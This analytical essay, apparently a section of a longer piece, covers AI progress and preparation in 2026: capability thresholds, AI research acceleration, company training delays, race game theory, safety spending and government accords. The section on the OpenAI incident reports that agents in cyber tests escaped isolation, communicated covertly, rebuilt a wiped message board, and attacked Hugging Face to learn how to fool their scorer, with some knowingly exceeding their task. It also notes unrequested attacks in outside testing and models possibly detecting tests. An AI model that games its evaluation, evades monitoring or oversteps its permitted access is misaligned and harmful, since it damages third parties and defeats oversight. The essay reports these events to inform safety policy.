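OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a Critical model as one that, without human help, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI first treated a model as High, the class below Critical, in February and classed Astra as Critical on 1 September. The company thus had seven months to prepare for the higher class after entering the lower one. That gap is only a loose measure of how fast the models improved, because a model can fall anywhere between two thresholds and OpenAI gave the February rating as a precaution.

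The slower series come mostly from real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark, and that charts based on them greatly overstate what AI can do in an actual job. By his calculation, the length of task that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. In OpenAI's figures, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved. If they handed over harder ones, the percentages understate the progress.

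Naam raises a good objection to forecasts that simply extend METR's curve, and the adoption figures support Narayanan and Kapoor on the gap between models and products. Slow adoption limits the damage a faulty system can do, but it also means that fewer people use the newest system and notice its faults before the next one arrives.

### Whether AI research sustains itself

The scouts would come faster if each party helped to train the next. Whether the process then keeps accelerating by itself depends on how much each improvement in AI speeds up research and how much harder the next improvement is. Suppose the first improvement takes 12 months and each one after it needs 50% more work. If every improvement makes research 20% faster, the second takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 15 months and the third nearly 19, so progress slows down even though AI is speeding up research. If every improvement doubles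 the speed of research, the second takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 9 months and the third under seven, so progress accelerates. In theory, infinitely many improvements would then fit into four years, but in practice something, such as a shortage of chips, would stop the acceleration.

The best evidence on the first quantity is METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. The estimate based on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

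METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, but less confident in most of its other conclusions. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison years may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff guessed that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, which METR treated as very weak evidence. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the work.

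None of this measures how much harder each improvement is than the last. People also still do the most important part of the work. In a reply to METR reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say by exactly how much. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. At OpenAI, researchers credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, although one specialist said that an agent had suggested important ones. Even so, in a survey of 101 of the same staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team for three months rather than lose its coding agents.

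In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reads METR's report as a sign that AI may be less than a year from designing its successors without people. He bases this on what he calls a naive extrapolation, and lists several ways it could fail. His stronger point is that released models alone can be read as showing a single jump with no lasting change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included, so people outside the companies, like observers who see only some of the alien scouts, could not clearly see it.

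When AI helps build better AI, new models arrive sooner, even if the process never becomes self-sustaining. While METR's staff were at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, the company finished training at least one more model and probably two.

### The warning at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into computer systems. It meant to keep the AI agents apart from one another and off the internet. But according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and some 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, covered mainly the week of the attack, and had to rely on AI agents that were often unreliable to read the records.

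The agents were trying to pass a test, but many had tasks that turned out to be impossible. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had misjudged the scorer, and the attack did not improve their scores. Some agents noted that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, while others refused. As a group they reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Grace had argued that power comes more from belonging to a society than from individual cleverness, and these agents had formed a crude society within days.

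OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot", but there were earlier warnings. Agents began leaving one another messages during training in May, and late that month an OpenAI team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know what the problem meant. Their repairs happened to wipe out the agents' message board, but the tests restarted and the agents had built another by 8 July. OpenAI detected unusual activity on its own systems on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

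People could therefore have corrected the mistake when it showed up about six weeks before the attack, but they didn't. OpenAI also never intended to release the main model involved, so the slow spread of AI through the economy offered no protection. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the safeguards on released products seem to work. OpenAI found that models were over a hundred times less likely to compromise its systems when run with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. It had not applied all those protections to its internal tests.

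OpenAI then paused some of its work, as its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes. It first halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then restored them one at a time. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. It also extended its monitoring, which uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any AI development for safety reasons. The company said the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face alone, since Astra's abilities had separately raised concern.

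The correction partly worked. In a simulated test that OpenAI built from the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get at forbidden targets 56% of the time and Astra never did. But after a research model reached a public chatbot in September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had teams of agents look for ways out and fixed the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

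The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of similar incidents across all the major AI companies, and that after the July attack it urged the companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the causes of the worst. Air-crash investigators have had powers like these for decades. Without such powers, people can learn from an AI's mistakes only what its developer is willing to investigate and publish.

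### No landing day

An alien landing would force governments to decide something that day, but a series of small steps might never do so, because each step seems ordinary once people are used to the last. Hinton made a similar point when he said that the aliens have already landed. Even OpenAI expected to recognise AGI only in retrospect. When it launched Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, guessed that people looking back in a couple of years would place the creation of AGI at about that time, and perhaps with that model.

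Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* that sceptics used to say AI would be dangerous only if somebody could "magically" get billions of dollars' worth of computing power and scale systems up a thousand times. Companies then got the computing power by ordinary means, and the idea no longer seemed magical.

Events in the summer of 2026 are partly reassuring on this point, since a step well short of superhuman AI did cause alarm. OpenAI paused training twice, and by August American lawmakers were pressing for an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). But the alarm came from a visible and embarrassing failure. More capable agents that hid their activity better would have caused less alarm, and people can't count on dangerous systems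 to fail visibly first.

They can decide beforehand what will count as an alarm, as the space agencies did when they chose a 1% chance of impact for asteroids. OpenAI's Critical threshold worked reasonably well as an alarm. In August, the company tightened its controls on evidence that Astra might have reached the threshold, without waiting to be sure. However, OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and judged the result itself, whereas three centres separately calculated the odds of an asteroid impact.

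The speed of AI research is harder to use as a trigger for action. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", and thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, as saying that it looks as if the company has already crossed it. McCandlish promised a report on where Anthropic stood. METR estimated the overall acceleration at between 1.3 and 3 times, so a government that had promised to act when the pace of progress doubled could not have told from that estimate whether it had.

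## What preparation means when the arrival can be delayed

Nobody on Earth can turn the alien ship around, but superhuman AI will arrive only if people build it. They could delay building it, build it only under certain conditions, or not build it at all. When Russell first used the comparison in 2013, he told his audience that people had some say over AI, but his email leaves that out.

The alien story leaves out the possibility of delay, so it can mislead people about whether superhuman AI is inevitable. A listener who agrees to treat AI like the alien ship has also agreed, without hearing any evidence, that AI is certain to come. The omission also makes the case for preparing look weaker than it is. If the aliens land in thirty years, a defence that takes thirty-five years to build would not be ready in time. If people can delay AI by ten years, they could still finish such a defence.

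Even if people can refuse to build superhuman AI, they still need to prepare, because refusing takes preparation too. Governments would have to agree on what nobody may build, find out who has enough chips to build it, and decide what to do about a country that breaks the agreement. Aliens who turned back would be gone, but a ban on superhuman AI would have to hold every year while chips get cheaper and more people learn how to use them. If there were a 3% chance each year that somebody broke the ban, the chance of a breach within thirty years would be 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%. Because a ban could fail, alignment research and defences would still be worth having.

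### Delay, conditions and refusal

How much a delay is worth depends on what people do with it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that slowing down made little sense when people first proposed it in 2023, because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. That year's models could not deceive or cheat much, so he compared studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are good enough subjects that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

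His argument about 2023 is reasonable for alignment research, but it doesn't apply to the rest of the preparation. Diplomats can negotiate a treaty and legislators can train inspectors without a deceptive model to study, and three more years would have helped them.

Delaying AI also delays the cures it might bring. Amodei's father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Suppose, using an invented figure, that each year of delay leads to ten million deaths that AI would have prevented, or one person in 800. Counting only lives, a year's delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.125 percentage points. Someone who puts that chance at 10%, the lower end of Hinton's range, should accept the delay if it removes more than an eightieth of the risk, while someone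 who puts it at 0.1% should reject the delay even if it removes all of the risk.

Setting safety conditions is a way to delay only the systems that people have reason to fear. Amodei wants authorities to be able to block the training or use of models that reach a given level of ability without matching safety and security. If the safety work keeps up, there is no delay. It is hard to judge whether it has kept up, because the science of testing models is young and a capable model may detect that it is being tested.

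A few politicians want to stop superintelligence from being built. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, wrote in November that Congress should pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Christiano takes a middle position. He thinks companies should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down more later, when it matters most.

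### Two builders

All of these options are harder than they look when several companies or states build at once. Suppose companies A and B are both close to superhuman AI, and each can either race or wait two years for its safety work to catch up. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both wait, 40% if only one waits and 50% if both race. If there is no catastrophe, companies that arrive together get 60 points each, while a company that arrives alone gets 80 and its rival gets 10. If there is a catastrophe, both get zero.

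| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A 54, B 54 | A 6, B 48 |
| A races | A 48, B 6 | A 30, B 30 |

Each figure is the chance of avoiding catastrophe multiplied by the prize, so if companies A and B both wait, each can expect 90% × 60 = 54, the best outcome for both. If B waits, A has no reason to race, because racing ahead would bring it only 48. But if B races, A gets 30 by racing and 6 by waiting.

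A's best choice therefore depends on *p*, the chance that B waits. Waiting is worth 54*p* + 6(1 − *p*) to A, and racing is worth 48*p* + 30(1 − *p*), so waiting is better only if *p* is above 80%. Two companies that sincerely want the delay could still both race if each thinks the other is only 70% likely to keep to it. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's example of hunters who catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

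The more rivals a builder has, the less likely it is that all of them will wait. If builder A has four rivals and each is independently 90% likely to wait, the chance that all four wait is only 66%.

Inspection makes waiting easier to justify. If A would discover B's cheating early enough to restart and finish nearly level, waiting alone might be worth 26 instead of 6, and A would need only 40% confidence in B. For this reason, Amodei's plan starts with what he calls embedded evaluators, outsiders such as METR's staff who have roughly the access of an employee. Unlike a company's rivals, they can check whether the company is keeping its promises. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

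Trust doesn't help if the prize for winning is large enough. If arriving alone were worth 100 points, racing against a rival that waits would bring 60, more than the 54 from waiting together. Each company would then do better to race whatever the other did, which is the prisoner's dilemma. The same is true if the companies don't believe in the danger, because without a risk of catastrophe, waiting together is worth 60 and racing ahead is worth 80. According to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), Donald Trump told reporters after meeting Xi Jinping in November that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's name for AI, short for "super intelligence". A government that believes this and thinks the danger is small has no reason to wait, even if it trusts its rival to wait too.

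The usual way out of a prisoner's dilemma is a law or treaty that penalises whoever races. Companies can't easily write one themselves. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination between them are legally difficult and will need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

He also relies on a gentler mechanism, the "race to the top". When Anthropic adopts a safety practice, some recruits choose the company for it. He asks them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In the example, this would add a few points to the value of waiting. But he admits that the method works best for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic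 draws its rivals into both races at once, a poor bargain if the standard of safety at the top is still far too low. (Mowshowitz is the blogger thezvi.)

### Slowing down alone

Anthropic has behaved as company A should when it doesn't trust B. It had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it withdrew the pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

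By September, Amodei was calling for a slowdown because AI was speeding up its own development and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet. His essay links to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter with the same goal. He wants to start with embedded evaluators, then have companies in democratic countries agree to limit the rate of progress, and then have governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

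Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disagreed three days later. ETV Bharat reports that he implied the industry did not need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety concerns. He is right that nobody needs an agreement if a company loses little by waiting alone, but such a small loss is more plausible for a delay of weeks than for one of years.

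On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay too. The company moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January, and will wait longer if its security and alignment work isn't good enough by then. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he called the six-week delay substantial, since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first.

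The company is also trying out a 14-day wait between the end of a new frontier model's training and its first use in improving later models, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Amodei wants a law that would set this wait at 60 to 90 days for every frontier company and let an agency extend it. The wait is meant to give human researchers time to study each model before it helps make the next one.

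These measures would gain little time if Eli Lifland's figures are roughly right. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) ran them through his group's forecasting model. The six-week delay postponed dangerous abilities by a median of two or three days, though he suspects the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because research at the company continues in the meantime. If Anthropic kept to it throughout, the 14-day rule postponed the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A 60-to-90-day rule postponed that by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The uncertainty around all these medians is wide.

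Lifland's main disagreement with Amodei is about how much time people need. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants a pause as soon as possible to signal seriousness, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international deal. He would resume development only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as he could without losing. By Amodei's own figures, the extra year or two he hopes for is longer than the American lead of 6 to 12 months, so even his plan needs China to slow down too, or the lead to grow. He asks for both, through talks with China and continued limits on the chips it can buy.

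Outsiders have trouble checking any of this. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts, and that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work under the 14-day rule. The post still concludes that there was some delay, because Anthropic's stock-market prospectus disclosed one of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. Companies kept releasing products in the meantime. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within a few weeks of one another.

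The delay doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic with investors. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons. Shareholders might not mind because, according to Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), only 27% of the $8.9 billion that Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026 went to serving paid use. The same article reports that companies issued over $500 billion of AI-related debt in 2026. Waiting may be much harder for these borrowers because they have interest to pay.

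### What people would do about the aliens

A government that took Russell's email seriously would probably start by trying to learn what the aliens want. It would also build defences, try to agree on a common position with other governments, and plan how to keep the country running if the landing went badly. Most of these preparations have a counterpart for AI.

| For the aliens | For AI | State in late 2026 |
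|---|---|---|
| Learn what they want | Alignment research, tests, tools for looking inside models | Growing, with real systems to study |
| Build defences | Secure software, new encryption, protection of models against theft, screening of DNA orders | Begun |
| Stop nations making separate deals | Rules that bind rival companies and states | Talks and mostly voluntary promises |
| Decide what to offer them | A position on how much power AI systems may have | None agreed |
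| Keep essential services running | Plans for working without AI, or while shutting it down | Apparently none published |
| No counterpart | Delay, conditions, refusal | Short delays by single companies |

Defences are also useful against human criminals, so people have reason to build them even if superhuman AI never comes. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that in early December the American government and eight large technology companies urged a rapid move to encryption that quantum computers can't break. Mowshowitz also notes in *AI #196* that the United States has a national policy on nucleic acid screening, in which firms that make DNA to order check orders for parts of dangerous viruses. However, defences can go out of date quickly. Anthropic had just published research on possible weaknesses in quantum-resistant encryption.

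The fourth row has no equivalent in today's alignment work. Even if people could make AI do what they intended, they would still have to decide how much of society to let it run. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote in November that people should not accept a "handover" to AI. Mowshowitz reports that many others now say the same, but he replies that ruling out a handover is not a plan, because the pressure to hand over power will be strong and the known alternatives look bad in other ways. People negotiating with aliens would at least know they were making concessions, whereas a company that lets an AI system make one more kind of decision may not notice that it has conceded anything.

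The most obvious gap is the lack of a continuity plan for AI. Governments' existing plans for power cuts and cyberattacks would help, but a plan for AI would also have to specify who can order a data centre to shut down, how hospitals and payments would work without the models they depend on, and how officials would communicate if they could not trust their computers. Christiano argued in his lectures that "just shut it down" is harder than it sounds. A small team could write and rehearse such a plan without a scientific breakthrough, so its absence is harder to excuse than slow progress in alignment.

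### Researchers and money

The Independent article said that too little serious research was being done and named four non-profit institutes as exceptions. These were examples, not a full count of the field, but they suggest how small it was.

The best recent count is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a forum post that lists organisations and estimates the staff of each. It counts about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in other work such as policy, up from a total of 400 in 2022. The new total may be too high, because some of the listed organisations also do a lot of other work. A commenter who works at one of them, listed with 25 staff, thought that perhaps a quarter of those staff were relevant to governing very powerful AI. The total may also be too low, because it leaves out researchers who spend only part of their time on safety.

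Parmy Olson (2026) suggested a lower number in March. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, she used a rough estimate of staffing at the AI companies to say that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Anthropic has since moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. One hundred people is equal to a sixth of all the technical safety staff in the 2025 count.

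Whichever figure is closer, the four authors' complaint about research is out of date as worded. Companies that barely existed or did not exist in 2014 now do much of the research, and the examples from Anthropic and METR described earlier are serious work. Their broader charge that experts were not doing all they could still holds, given the spending figures.

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The only overall estimate of spending on safety research is a weak one of $150–400 million a year, from Longterm Wiki's machine-compiled page *Safety Research & Resources*. On those figures, the four companies planned to spend about $1,800 to $4,800 on buildings and equipment for every dollar of safety research. The wiki's own ratio of 1 to 10,000 looks too extreme, since it would imply that $1.5–4 trillion a year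 is spent on making AI more capable.

Even the lower ratios exaggerate the neglect somewhat, because data centres also run email and online shops, and safety researchers use them too. The safety estimate also probably misses much of what companies spend on their own safety work, such as OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. But even if safety spending were $4 billion, ten times the wiki's highest figure, it would be about half of one per cent of what the four companies plan to spend.

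Money is an imperfect measure of preparation, because nobody knows how to turn another $100 billion into reliable alignment, and a treaty costs very little to write. The comparison is more useful for judging speed, since most of this spending helps bring the arrival closer.

### What governments have agreed to

Governments now employ people to examine frontier models. Christiano was head of safety at the main American agency for this from 2024 to 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, with OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. The Next Web reports that the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had looked safer than Sol in OpenAI's own simulated test. The two tests measured different things under different conditions, but the contrast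 is a good reason to want testers who don't work for the developer.

The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by about thirty countries, also gives governments a shared account of the evidence, but it does not commit them to anything.

The European Union has gone furthest towards making preparation compulsory. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for makers of general-purpose models. But the EU has postponed the act's duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review. In the United States, some states have acted ahead of Congress. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to WXXI News, and Illinois has taken up the subject in SB 315.

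Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety on his first day back in office in January 2025. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that in June 2026 he signed an order setting up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. Senator Mark Warner welcomed the new order but complained that the administration was rebuilding what it had hastily taken apart (O'Brien, 2026).

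The White House accord of 29 September is voluntary as well. It asks companies to control their models' risks, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee this work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord, along with OpenAI's president. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, although their companies are two of the four behind the $725 billion.

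In late September, the two leading states, the United States and China, set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which match closely except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the talks are also meant to share good practice in testing advanced models. An incident channel would help in the two-builder example by giving each side some evidence of the danger, but it wouldn't show either side whether the other is waiting.

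When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, according to Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how it will work. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation at the same summit, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. Trump later said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value.

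Neither government has agreed to slow down. The United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips three days before the summit, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent said the agreement on military AI would not affect the competition for supremacy. Limits on chips could lengthen the American lead and so give the United States more room to slow down, but China has little reason to respond by slowing down too.

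The casual reply in the 2014 article therefore no longer describes governments, which have taken note of the warning and begun to discuss it. The article's complaint still applies to commitments, because outside the EU and a few American states, nearly every promise described here is voluntary, and whoever made it can withdraw it, as Anthropic did in February.
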